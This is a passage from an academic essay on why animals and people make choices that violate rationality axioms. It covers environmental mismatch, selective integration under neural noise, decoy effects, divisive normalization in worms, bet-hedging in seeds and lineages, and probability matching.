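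In all of these explanations, the laboratory differs from the environment in which the rule evolved. Hunger, recent conditions and early bad news are useful guides in the wild, but the experimenter has made them useless in the laboratory. Engineers face a similar problem when they train an AI system in one setting and use it in another.

Fawcett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. They cite data in which each basketball shot is independent of the last, yet fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again. Most natural resources come in clumps, so someone who has just found a berry is likely to find another nearby, and people may expect the same pattern in basketball. A placebo might work because a patient's body delays a demanding immune response until conditions seem favourable, and treatment suggests that they are.

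Stories like these are easy to invent, because for almost any mistake someone can imagine an environment in which it would have been a good idea. *The roots of rationality* mentions the objection that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain everything as optimal in some way.

A mismatch explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts when the mistake will disappear. In the delayed-signal experiment, for example, the starlings would have gone on choosing the 20% key if they simply liked predictable outcomes. The contrast model also makes a risky prediction, that animals thoroughly familiar with how conditions change should show little contrast. Fawcett and colleagues suggest exposing groups of animals to different patterns of change and comparing their biases.

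They also expect stronger biases in species whose food supply fluctuates a lot, such as fruit and nectar specialists, than in grazers. The existing evidence doesn't settle this. Researchers have found successive contrast in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. To test the prediction with these findings, researchers would need to measure how much each species' natural environment fluctuates and allow for unpublished negative results. Related species may also share a bias, or lack one, simply because they inherited similar brains.

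The most direct test would be to let the biases evolve, and Fawcett and colleagues propose doing this with fruit flies, nematodes and other organisms that have short generations. To test state-dependent valuation, researchers could keep some populations where the best food differs between rich and poor times, and others where the same food is always best. If the 2012 simulation is right, the bias should become stronger in the first group than in the second. If the bias arises only because animals remember how much good a meal did them, both groups should keep it, because food is worth more to a hungry animal in either environment.

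## Inconsistency that offsets noise and limited computation

If a mismatch explanation is right, the animal would do better in the laboratory without its bias. Other inconsistencies could help a chooser even there, because they make up for faults in its brain. Neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input, so calculations that pass through many neurons pick up random errors. These errors may make an inconsistent policy the best one for the chooser, even if a consistent policy would be best without them.

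### Turning down the loser

Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) propose in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that people compare options one attribute at a time and partly ignore whichever option is worse on that attribute. They call this selective integration.

Suppose an employer is comparing two job candidates, A and B. She keeps a running total for each and updates both totals as she considers each attribute. Her rule for A is

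new total = (1 − λ) · old total + g · score + noise,

where λ is the fraction of the old total that fades from memory. The weight g is 1 if A has the higher score on that attribute and 1 − w if A has the lower one. The rule for B is the same. If w is 0, both scores count in full, and if w is 1, the lower score counts for nothing.

This rule can produce a cycle among equally good candidates.

| | A | B | C |
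|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Motivation | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Experience | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Suppose w is 0.5 and there is no fading or noise. When the employer compares A with B, A gets 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 and B gets 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5, so she prefers A. Likewise, she prefers B to C and C to A, because each candidate beats the next on two of the three attributes. She loses nothing here because the candidates are equally good. But if B's score for experience rose to 24, B would be four points better than A, and she would still choose A.

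Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on when the noise arises. Early noise affects the scores before the employer compares them, as when she misreads a test result, while late noise affects the totals as she adds them up. Equal weighting is best if all the noise is early. But late noise does less damage when the gap between the totals is large, and shrinking the losing scores widens it.

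In one of the paper's simulations, the better option's scores average 100 and the worse option's average 95, both with a standard deviation of 10. The chooser adds up 12 pairs of scores without any fading. The chance of choosing the better option is as follows.

| Late noise in each total, per step | Equal weighting (w = 0) | Selective integration (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 86% |
| Standard deviation of 15 | 75% | 84% |

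Without late noise, selective integration does slightly worse, because the poorer option sometimes wins more of the comparisons, but it does much better when late noise is present. More early noise makes selective integration less useful, since winning a single comparison is then weaker evidence that an option is better.

If the brain quadrupled both scores before the late noise arose, the chooser would in theory do even better, choosing correctly 87% of the time with no cycles. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that strongly amplifying both inputs could work better, but they doubt that brains could sustain it, because neurons use energy when they fire. Selective integration is therefore a violation under limits, which include energy as well as noise.

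### Do people use this rule?

In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars each, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds, and chose the stream whose bars were taller on average. In some trials, the two streams contained the same heights in a different order, so that one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs but their averages were equal. People chose that stream 61% to 63% of the time.

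When one stream really was taller, people were 23 percentage points more accurate if it was also the more variable stream than if it was the less variable one. Counting wins can't explain this, but selective integration can, because a variable stream's tallest bars count in full while its shortest ones are partly ignored. Time pressure alone doesn't explain the preference for frequent winners, which persisted when the bars appeared at one pair a second and was stronger with twelve pairs than with six.

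The fourth experiment tested transitivity directly. Twenty-one people chose between job candidates whose scores for intelligence, motivation and experience appeared as bars, and each person saw every pair from one set of three candidates 162 times. Eleven people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, though one of them cycled in the opposite direction to the one predicted. If choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings, the rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%. Only three people exceeded that limit. The most extreme chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% and C over A 82%, a total of 243%.

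Changing rankings remain possible for most of the others, but it is hard to see why anyone's ranking of the same bars would keep changing. One possible reason is that people gave more weight to whichever attribute came last, but this had a negligible effect in simulations.

People with more late noise, as estimated from their choices, tended to have a higher w, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. We would expect this if people adjust the rule to suit their own noise.

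Two members of the same team, Moran and Summerfield, later helped produce evidence that people are poor at noticing such noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019), people judged the average tilt of eight striped patches. The researchers either lowered the contrast, which made each patch harder to see, or varied the tilts more, which made them harder to average. Each change lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

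On some trials, people also saw a cue that was right 75% of the time. They relied on it more when the contrast was low, as they should have, but less when the tilts were varied. In another experiment, they could skip a judgement in return for a 75% chance of being marked correct. They skipped varied-tilt trials less often than low-contrast trials, although they were about equally accurate on both. They seemed not to realize how many errors they made in combining what they saw.

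This makes it unlikely that people work out how noisy they are and adjust w on each trial. But Herce Castañón and colleagues varied the difficulty from trial to trial, while the correlation with w is between people. Evolution or long practice could give each person a fixed habit that suits their usual level of noise, without their being aware of it.

### Exaggerated values

Distorted values can also help a noisy chooser by making differences larger. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, published in November 2026, Wu and Pulcu model an agent that chooses between pairs of gambles. A gamble that pays m with probability p has a subjective value of

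m^ρ · p.

The agent is risk-neutral if ρ is 1 and risk-seeking if ρ is higher. If one gamble's subjective value exceeds the other's by d, the agent chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). If β is low, the agent chooses almost at random unless d is large.

Wu and Pulcu found that a lone agent earned more by being risk-seeking (ρ = 1.5) when β was 0.4 or less, and by being risk-neutral when β was 0.8 or more. Two choices with β at 0.2 show why. In each, the first gamble pays 20 on average and the second pays 18.

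| Choice | Risk-neutral agent takes the better gamble | Risk-seeking agent takes the better gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 40, or 50% chance of 36 | 60% | 98% |
| 80% chance of 25, or 20% chance of 90 | 60% | 0% |

In the first choice, raising the rewards to the power of 1.5 increases the difference from 2 to about 18, so even a noisy agent rarely chooses wrong. But it also leads the agent to wrongly choose long shots, as in the second choice. With less noise, the risk-neutral agent gets both choices right without exaggerating the rewards.

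The risk-seeking agent does better because its subjective values are larger, not because it seeks risk. If it divided those values by ten, so that a certain 100 was again worth 100, the difference in the first choice would shrink to 1.8 and it would do no better than a risk-neutral agent.

Wu and Pulcu ran larger simulations in which 1,000 strategies compete, and the results support this reading. They describe the overall winner as risk-seeking because it raises rewards to the power of 1.88. But it also distorts probabilities, with nearly the same effect as raising them to the power of 1.86. Because the two powers are nearly equal, it ranks gambles almost exactly by their average payoff and only magnifies the differences. Unlike the risk-seeking agent in the table, it would take the 80% chance of 25.

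It is also unclear how many people are noisy enough to benefit. Wu and Pulcu cite a typical human β of about 2.6. They also mention two studies in which some participants had a β below 0.8: 19% of the 16 participants in one and 29% of the 69 in the other.

### What a decoy says about the other options

Selective integration and exaggerated values both discard or distort information. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, by Howes and colleagues, describes a chooser that becomes inconsistent by using more information. It estimates each gamble's average payoff by multiplying the prize by the probability, with some random error. It also notes which gamble has the bigger prize and which has the better odds. It then chooses the gamble with the highest expected payoff, given both kinds of evidence.

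The psychologist Douglas Wedell asked people to choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are both worth about $10 on average. Sometimes he added a decoy, a 78% chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the first gamble. At other times the decoy was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble in both respects. On about 20% of such pairs of problems, people switched between the two original gambles, each time choosing the one that was clearly better than the decoy.

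To see why this could make sense, suppose a person can't multiply and can tell only which gamble has the better odds and which has the bigger prize. In her experience, every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely, as is every prize from $0 to $36, and the two are independent.

On average, the gamble with the better odds has a 67% chance of winning $12, and the other has a 33% chance of winning $24. Both are worth about $8, so the chooser has no reason to prefer either. A third gamble, added as a decoy, has worse odds and a smaller prize than the first but better odds than the second.

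| Gamble | Rank on odds | Rank on prize | Average odds | Average prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Best | Middle | 75% | $18 | $13.50 |
| Second | Worst | Best | 25% | $27 | $6.75 |
| Decoy | Middle | Worst | 50% | $9 | $4.50 |

She learns from the decoy that the first gamble's prize isn't the smallest available and that the second gamble's odds are worse than even a bad option's. This raises the chance that the first gamble is worth more than the second from one half to five sixths. Natenzon uses similar reasoning to explain the túngara frogs' choices.

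If she can also multiply, but unreliably, she should weigh the two kinds of evidence against each other. Suppose her calculation favours the second gamble. To have the best chance of picking the better gamble, she should trust the calculation only if it is right more than five times out of six.

In simulations by Howes and colleagues, a chooser that used both kinds of evidence earned more than one that only calculated, as long as the calculations were noisy. The model also reproduced a control result from Wedell's experiment, in which a decoy placed to favour neither gamble caused no switching.

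Other tests are less favourable. The model implies that seeing a superior option they cannot choose should make people less likely to choose the option it beats. One study of gambles found this. But in a study of 262 people choosing consumer products, 79 were consistently drawn towards the option that the unavailable one beat and only 27 away from it, while the rest showed little effect.

The model's treatment of time pressure is also rather flexible. Decoys affect people less when they have to hurry, and Howes and colleagues explain this by assuming that haste makes it harder to see which option ranks higher. If they had assumed instead that haste mainly disrupts people's calculations, the model would have predicted that decoys affect hurried people more.

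The argument also depends on how the gambles' odds relate to their prizes. If better odds always came with proportionally smaller prizes, every gamble would have the same expected value, and their ranks would be useless for choosing between them. Wedell's main gambles all had expected values of about $10, so switching between them made essentially no difference to his participants' expected winnings.

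In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) varied how much people stood to lose, on average, by choosing the worse gamble. In their first experiment, decoys reliably shifted people's choices when the average payoffs of the two main gambles differed by 0 or 3 points, but not when they differed by 6 or 9. In a second experiment with written gambles, the effect shrank steadily as the better gamble's advantage grew, and it was gone by the time that gamble was worth four times as much as the other.

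So decoys can lead people to choose a gamble that pays less. The experimenters placed the decoy next to the worse gamble as often as the better one, so its position did not indicate which was better. The participants may have been following a rule that works where decoys are informative. The decoy effect shrank as the difference between the gambles grew, which fits this account because even a noisy calculation can detect a large difference. But it also fits any account in which decoys have a small influence that a large difference can outweigh.

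### Fitting values into a limited range

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, but an animal may have to choose between small scraps of food one day and whole carcasses the next. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the value of a food and reaches its maximum of 200 spikes a second at 1,000 units. The neuron would then fire 2 times a second for a food worth 10 units and 1.6 times a second for one worth 8, and these rates are almost impossible to tell apart.

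Divisive normalization solves this problem by dividing each option's value by the total value on offer:

firing rate for A = 200 · v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + ...).

Foods worth 10 and 8 now produce rates of 111 and 89, and so do foods worth 1,000 and 800. If a third food worth 9 is added to the foods worth 10 and 8, their rates fall to 74 and 59, and the gap between them shrinks from 22 to 15. If each rate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20, the animal would rank the food worth 10 above the food worth 8 78% of the time without the third food and 70% of the time with it, which breaks the constant-ratio rule.

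*A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice* (Rigoli, Mathys and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar rescaling from how an ideal learner updates its expectations. In this model, an option's value is the difference between its reward and the reward the agent expected, multiplied by a factor that increases with the agent's uncertainty about what to expect. A small reward can then count as a loss for an agent that expected a large one, as in the contrast experiments.

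The updating is sound, but why an agent should choose by these values is less clear. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 5, is equally uncertain about the average reward and about individual rewards, and is offered 8 and 10. If it considers the 8 first, it values the 8 at 1.5. It then expects 6.5 and is more certain of that estimate, so it values the 10 at only about 1.2. It would tend to choose the smaller reward because it considered that reward first.

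### Worms with shared neurons

The clearest evidence that normalization causes inconsistent choices comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) put a few hundred worms at a time on a plate with drops of different odours and counted how many reached each drop.

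Adding a third odour usually didn't affect the worms' preference between the other two. The exceptions involved neurons that detect more than one odour. The worm has two AWC neurons, known as "on" and "off". Both detect benzaldehyde, but only the "on" neuron detects butanone. A separate pair, the AWA neurons, detects pyrazine. Worms preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine, but adding butanone weakened this preference. Other combinations with the same kind of overlap reversed the preference.

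Suppose each neuron's response to an odour is the odour's strength divided by one plus the total strength of the odours the neuron detects. The worm adds up the responses from all its neurons. With made-up strengths of 4 for benzaldehyde, 3 for pyrazine and 5 for butanone, the totals are as follows.

| Odours on the plate | Benzaldehyde | Pyrazine | Butanone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzaldehyde and pyrazine | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | |
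| All three | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 | 0.5 |

Butanone is the least attractive of the three odors, but it halves one neuron's response to benzaldehyde and leaves the response to pyrazine unchanged. The worm therefore switches from benzaldehyde to pyrazine.

Cohen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how much the odours overlapped. Mutant worms with two "on" neurons and no "off" neuron reversed their preferences at lower concentrations of butanone. When the favourite odour was one that all four neurons detect, so that butanone interfered with only a quarter of the signal, normal worms showed no consistent violations, but the mutants again did. The model also correctly predicted a violation through the "off" neuron before the researchers had observed one. However, they chose the model's parameters by hand, so it accounts for the direction of the effects but not their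 size.

A mixture of benzaldehyde and butanone was more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, so the worms weren't avoiding an unpleasant combination. Cohen and colleagues describe the inconsistency as a flaw rather than a useful trait. They suggest that the worm benefits from detecting many odours with few neurons, and that occasional inconsistency may be a drawback of doing so. They didn't measure whether the worms benefited overall.

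Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, looked for cycles in the same species. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options: seven substances at various doses and a drop with no attractant. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option was more attractive by itself. Of the 243 sets of three different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% formed a full cycle.

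Worms did show one robust cycle, preferring trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Changing rankings don't explain the cycle, because the few worms that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl mostly chose diacetyl when tested again. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole had no effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Recordings from the worms' AWC pair of neurons showed a similar asymmetry.

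### Disputed evidence in people

If people normalize values, a valuable third option should make them worse at choosing between the other two, even when the third is unavailable. One experiment found this effect, but a later attempt to replicate it failed. Other researchers reported that people instead chose better when the unavailable option was valuable.

Cao and Tsetsos (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed five datasets from 144 people. Some trials offered two gambles, and others offered the same two plus a third marked as unavailable. The third gamble's value appeared to improve people's choices just as much in the matching two-gamble trials, where it was never shown.

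The cause was the experimenters' selection of gambles. People seemed to add the size and probability of a reward instead of multiplying them, and the more valuable distractors happened to appear with pairs that are easier to tell apart by adding. After accounting for this, Cao and Tsetsos found that valuable distractors made choices slightly worse. Normalization predicts an effect in this direction, but selective integration also reproduces it, so the result doesn't show which mechanism people use.

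### When the noise disappears

Reducing noise makes these biases less useful but doesn't necessarily remove them. A chooser that can adapt will drop a bias that no longer helps, while one with a fixed bias will keep it and make worse choices because of it.

| Bias | Limit that makes it useful | Best policy without that limit | What happens if the chooser keeps the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective integration | Late noise | Weight all scores equally | Cycles continue, and it sometimes takes the worse option |
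| Using decoys as evidence | Errors in calculating value | Rely on the calculation | Decoys still cause reversals |
| Exaggerating large rewards | Noise in the final choice | Rank gambles by average payoff | It takes long shots that pay less |
| Dividing by the whole menu's value | Limited firing rates | Use the values as they are | Nothing, if the rates are also free of noise |
| Dividing within shared neurons | Too few neurons for separate signals | Signal each option separately | Reversals continue |

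Normalization across a whole menu divides every value by the same total, which preserves their order, so it causes errors only when the rates are noisy. In the worm example, butanone changes the order even without noise. Separate neurons for each odour would therefore make the worm consistent, but more precise neurons would not.

The effect of removing noise also depends on which noise is removed. Selective integration is more useful to a chooser with perfect eyesight and noisy addition than to one with poor eyesight, because early noise makes the winner of each comparison less informative. Perfect arithmetic makes decoys irrelevant only if the chooser knows the true odds and prizes. For example, someone who can multiply perfectly but has to guess how reliable a used car is can still learn something from the other cars on the lot.

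## Randomizing when relatives share the same luck

Noise is a nuisance for the choosers described so far, but natural selection sometimes favours random choice, even in animals whose brains are perfectly reliable. If an animal's relatives face the same weather and follow the same rule, they may all make the same mistake. A rule that leaves the choice partly to chance prevents this.

### Why the average misleads

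Suppose, with invented numbers, that good and bad years are equally likely. An organism has to develop into one of two types before it can tell which kind of year is coming. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a good year and none in a bad one. Type B always leaves 1. Parents die after breeding, and their offspring inherit their rule for choosing a type.

Type A leaves 1.5 offspring on average, so it looks like the better choice. But if every member of a lineage becomes an A, the first bad year wipes them all out. Suppose instead that each member becomes an A with probability x. A large lineage then multiplies by 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x in a good year and by 1 − x in a bad one. Over one good and one bad year, in either order, it grows by a factor of

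(1 + 2x)(1 − x) = 1 + x − 2x²,

which is highest when x is 0.25.

| Chance of becoming an A | Average offspring in one year | Growth over one good and one bad year | Size of a lineage of 1,000 after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1.125 | 1.125 | 3,247 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 1.375 | 0.625 | 9 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Lineages grow by multiplication, so their long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of their yearly growth factors. Over two years, this is the square root of the product of the two factors, or about 1.06 a year when x is 25%. Variation between years lowers the geometric mean, and a single year with a growth factor of zero makes it zero. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes John Gillespie's approximation, which subtracts half the variance from the arithmetic mean. When x is 25%, that gives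 1.125 − 0.07, or about 1.05.

This penalty applies only to shared luck. A harsh winter can kill a whole population, but a predator may catch one animal and miss its sister. If each A's luck were independent of the others', a large lineage of As would leave close to 1.5 offspring per member every year and soon outnumber the rest. Okasha notes that most real risks are partly shared and partly individual.

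The decisions to become an A, however, must not be shared. If a single coin flip decided for the whole lineage, everyone would be an A in one year out of four, and the lineage would die out the first time this happened in a bad year.

### Seeds that wait

Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* describes seed dormancy as the best-studied example in plants. Some of a plant's seeds stay in the soil even when conditions are right for germination, so a drought can't kill them all. A germinating seed is like type A, and a dormant seed is like type B because it is still one seed the following year.

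The theory predicts more dormancy where success is less reliable. Suppose a germinated seed produces 1.5 new seeds on average in each of two species. In the first species, it produces 3 in half of all years and none in the rest. In the second, it produces 2 in three-quarters of years and none in the rest. If dormant seeds always survive, the first species should germinate 25% of its seeds each year and the second 50%.

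In 22 years of records on ten species of desert annuals, the species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds. Their success also tended to depend more on rainfall, which plants in the same place share. Ten species is a small sample, but the data come from the plants' natural environment, which is rare in tests of adaptive inconsistency.

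In 1982, William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called such strategies adaptive coin-flipping. In *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics*, Kaplan and Cooper (1984) applied the idea to amphibians, whose eggs can vary greatly in size within one population. That variation is hard to explain if there is a single best size.

*How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares the strategy to spreading money across investments. But *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) points out that the case for maximizing the geometric mean is stronger in biology than in finance. As Paul Samuelson argued, investors should maximize it only if they have a particular attitude to risk. Others may reasonably accept slower long-run growth for a higher average return, but a lineage that grew more slowly in the long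 run would eventually be outnumbered.

### A preference that independence forbids

For the individual, a 25% chance of becoming an A is a lottery between two outcomes, being an A and being a B. Under the independence axiom, an agent can't prefer such a lottery to both of its outcomes. If the agent likes B at least as much as A, replacing the 25% chance of A with B can't make the lottery worse. The agent then gets B for certain, so B must be at least as good as the lottery. If the agent prefers A, then A is better than the lottery by the same argument. An agent that is indifferent between A and B may randomize, but it can't strictly prefer randomizing to choosing one of them.

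The lineage's preferences are coherent. Its options are the possible values of x, and it can rank them by the expected logarithm of yearly growth,

½ · log(1 + 2x) + ½ · log(1 − x).

When x is 25%, chance determines whether each individual becomes an A or a B, but about a quarter of a large lineage's members become As every year, so the lineage as a whole isn't gambling between the two.

Okasha explains that the two points of view diverge when individual and shared risks are combined, as they are here, where the weather is shared and the coin flips are not. Selection favours maximizing the expected number of offspring if all risk is individual, and the expected logarithm of that number if all risk is shared. In both of these cases, the individual has a utility function that depends only on its own offspring.

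The economist Arthur Robson found that this can even lead an individual to choose an option that looks worse in every respect. In his example, recounted by Okasha, everyone who takes the first option leaves the same number of offspring, either 9 or 1 with equal chances. Those who take the second each have a separate, even chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. An individual that cares only about its own offspring should take the first, which offers the same odds and a higher possible number. But a large population taking the second grows by a factor of 4.75 each generation, or about 22.6 over two. A population taking the first grows only ninefold over one good and one bad generation, so selection favours the second option.

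Robson (1996) found in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that selection generally makes individuals more averse to risks they share than to risks they face separately. This stronger aversion to shared risks does not come from noisy choice, unlike the risk-seeking in Wu and Pulcu's simulations. But it may depend on how shared bad luck occurs. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models a population that changes continuously and separates gradual changes in birth and death rates from disasters that kill many individuals at once. The part of the utility that deals with gradual changes has the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern form.

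### Matching the odds

When people guess the flips of a biased coin, they often guess heads at about the rate it comes up. This is called probability matching, and it lowers their accuracy. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while matching is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Researchers have also reported matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

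Brennan and Lo suggest that randomizing evolved because relatives share the same luck. In their model, each individual makes one choice in its life. In 60% of generations, action *a* yields 3 offspring and action *b* yields none, and in the other 40% the yields are reversed. If a fraction f of a large lineage chooses *a*, the lineage multiplies by 3f in the first kind of generation and by 3(1 − f) in the second. Its long-run growth is highest when f is 60%.

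| Share choosing *a* | Average offspring | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 0 |

Exact matching is a special case. For types A and B, the best chance of becoming an A is 25%, although good years come half the time, because a B still leaves one offspring in a good year. Brennan and Lo's general condition uses the ratio of one action's offspring to the other's in each kind of year. Randomizing is best only if this ratio and its reciprocal both average more than one over all years. If type A left 0.6 offspring or more in bad years, for instance, every member of the lineage should become an A.

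They argue that this could explain why experiments don't always find matching. But their model is about a single choice that determines how many offspring an individual leaves, while the people and animals in these experiments make many small choices. Food from many small choices adds up instead of multiplying, so an animal gets the most by always picking the more likely side. The model could then explain matching in the laboratory only if it were a habit carried over from more consequential choices. Alternatively, people may match because they are looking for streaks, as they do in basketball. An experiment could help separate these explanations by testing whether people match more when a wrong guess would hurt their whole family at once.

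### Acting as if times were better or worse

Shared luck can also make animals look pessimistic. An organism that cared only about its average number of offspring would be indifferent between types A and B if it believed that two years in three were bad, since A would then average 1 offspring, the same as B. The fastest-growing lineage therefore contains individuals who seem willing to become Bs because they overestimate the chance of a bad year. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* reaches a similar conclusion, because a single zero is so damaging to anything that grows by multiplication.

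Fawcett and colleagues describe a model in which this depends on how far offspring travel. Animals live in patches of habitat that change between good and bad independently of one another. If most offspring stay where they were born, a bad generation can wipe out a whole family, so selection favours pessimism. If more of them disperse, the family spreads its risk over many patches, and selection favours less pessimism.

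When conditions also persist from one generation to the next, selection can favour optimism. Suppose a family is spread over many patches, half of them good, and each patch stays the same for two generations before the offspring scatter again. A bold parent leaves 1.8 offspring in a good patch and none in a bad one, for an average of 0.9, while a cautious parent always leaves 1. But a bold founder in a good patch has 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 grandchildren, so bold founders average 1.62 grandchildren over all patches, compared with 1 for cautious founders. A parent that counted only its own offspring would choose boldness only if it believed that more than 56% of patches were good.

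Optimism can also be best for an individual even when relatives play no role. For example, an animal might have to survive 30 days before it can breed. Predators are common in half of all seasons and rare in the rest, and the animal can't tell which kind of season it is in. Spending more time hiding protects it from predators but makes it slightly more likely to starve.

| | Hides often | Hides seldom |
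|---|---|---|
| Daily survival, predators common | 80% | 70% |
| Daily survival, predators rare | 98% | 99% |
| Chance of surviving 30 days, if predator numbers last all season | 27% | 37% |
| Chance of surviving 30 days, if they change at random every day | 3% | 0.6% |

If predator numbers stay the same all season, the animal should behave as if predators were rare, because if they are common it will almost certainly die whatever it does. If predator numbers change at random every day, it should hide often.

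The word "optimism" is somewhat misleading here, since an animal that knew the exact odds would make the same choice. In *Is optimism optimal?*, Houston, Trimmer and colleagues found that researchers often define optimism and pessimism poorly when applying the terms to animals.

### Offspring as a share of the population

Cooper and Kaplan saw coin-flipping as a kind of altruism, because the organisms that become Bs leave fewer offspring on average than those that become As, apparently for the good of the lineage. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen objects to this way of counting offspring. He divides an individual's offspring by the population's average for that year, because one offspring in a population of ten is 10% of the next generation, while a thousand in a population of a million are only 0.1%.

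Suppose a quarter of the population are As. The population then averages 1.5 offspring in a good year and 0.75 in a bad one. Relative to that average, an A leaves 3 / 1.5 = 2 in a good year and none in a bad one, for an average of 1. A B leaves 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 in a good year and 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 in a bad one, which also averages 1, so neither is making a sacrifice.

| Share of As in the population | Average relative offspring of an A | Average relative offspring of a B |
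|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Being an A is better when As make up less than 25% of the population, and being a B is better when they make up more. At exactly 25%, an individual that maximizes its expected relative offspring is indifferent between being an A, being a B, and any lottery over the two, which is consistent with independence. Maximizing expected relative offspring also explains the apparent pessimism, because an offspring counts for twice as much in a bad year as in a good one.

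Grafen accepts that the genotype with the highest geometric mean wins, but he objects to treating the genotype as the decision-maker, because the individuals who share it don't decide anything together. He also shows that variation in one individual's number of offspring needn't matter. Suppose half of all years are wet and half are dry, and each offspring can survive in only one type of year. A mother who produces equal numbers of wet-year and dry-year offspring does no better than one who flips a coin and produces only one type, as long as other mothers flip their own coins.

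However, indifference doesn't explain why lineages that randomize outlast those that don't. When a quarter of the population are As, a small family that always produces As has the same expected relative number of offspring as everyone else. But each year it has an even chance of doubling its share of the population or dying out. After ten years, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, with about 1,024 times its original share. Its expected share hasn't changed, but almost every such family has died out. We therefore need the geometric mean to predict which families will persist, because expected relative offspring only identify the right mix for the population.

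Okasha doubts that evolution could easily produce animals that care about their relative number of offspring. Such an animal would have to keep track of how everyone else was doing, which is probably impossible for most species. Evolution may only be able to make animals want more offspring, or things that lead to them, such as food and sex. If so, an animal's best choices will sometimes violate independence when judged by what it wants. Rats violate independence in experiments, in much the same way as people, but there is no direct evidence that shared luck is the reason.

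## Whether a fuller description removes the inconsistency

Whether randomizing violates independence depends on whether we define an individual's outcomes as its own offspring or as its share of the next generation. Other inconsistencies also depend on how an observer describes the options, so a full enough description might remove them all.

The economist Herbert Gintis took roughly this view of the 2014 model in which the best foraging policy produces a cycle among three foods. In a Nature News article that BioEd Online republished, he said that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" about the result, because the forager has more than three options. In the example with foods A, B and C, eating A when C is present is a different option from eating A when C is absent, because when C is present the forager has a better use for the next ten minutes. Described this way, the forager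 has five options, and its preferences among them don't form a cycle. It prefers A to B when C is absent, and ranks B first, C second and A last when C is present.

Trimmer, one of the modellers, said in the same article that an individual can make intransitive choices without making a mistake. He and Gintis disagree about whether the forager's choices are intransitive, not about what it should eat. Whether the choices are intransitive depends on how many options one counts.

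Another way to remove the cycle is to apply the axioms to whole policies, as Fawcett and colleagues suggest. The forager then chooses only once, taking the policy that brings in the most food, and a single choice can't be inconsistent. To test whether the forager ranks policies by yield, an experimenter would have to change the environment. For example, the experimenter could make C equally common in rich and poor habitats and see whether the forager stops using C as a guide.

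### What a menu can reveal

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's objectives or values. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote one of his examples in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest would like an apple, but if only one is left, she politely takes nothing, like the guest with the mangoes. If there are two, she takes one. The second apple reverses her preference between the first apple and nothing, which violates IIA, but her behaviour isn't odd.

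In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays home if the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by describing the consequences more fully. Tea at a house where people take cocaine is worse than tea at a house where they don't, and the offer shows that people take cocaine at this one.

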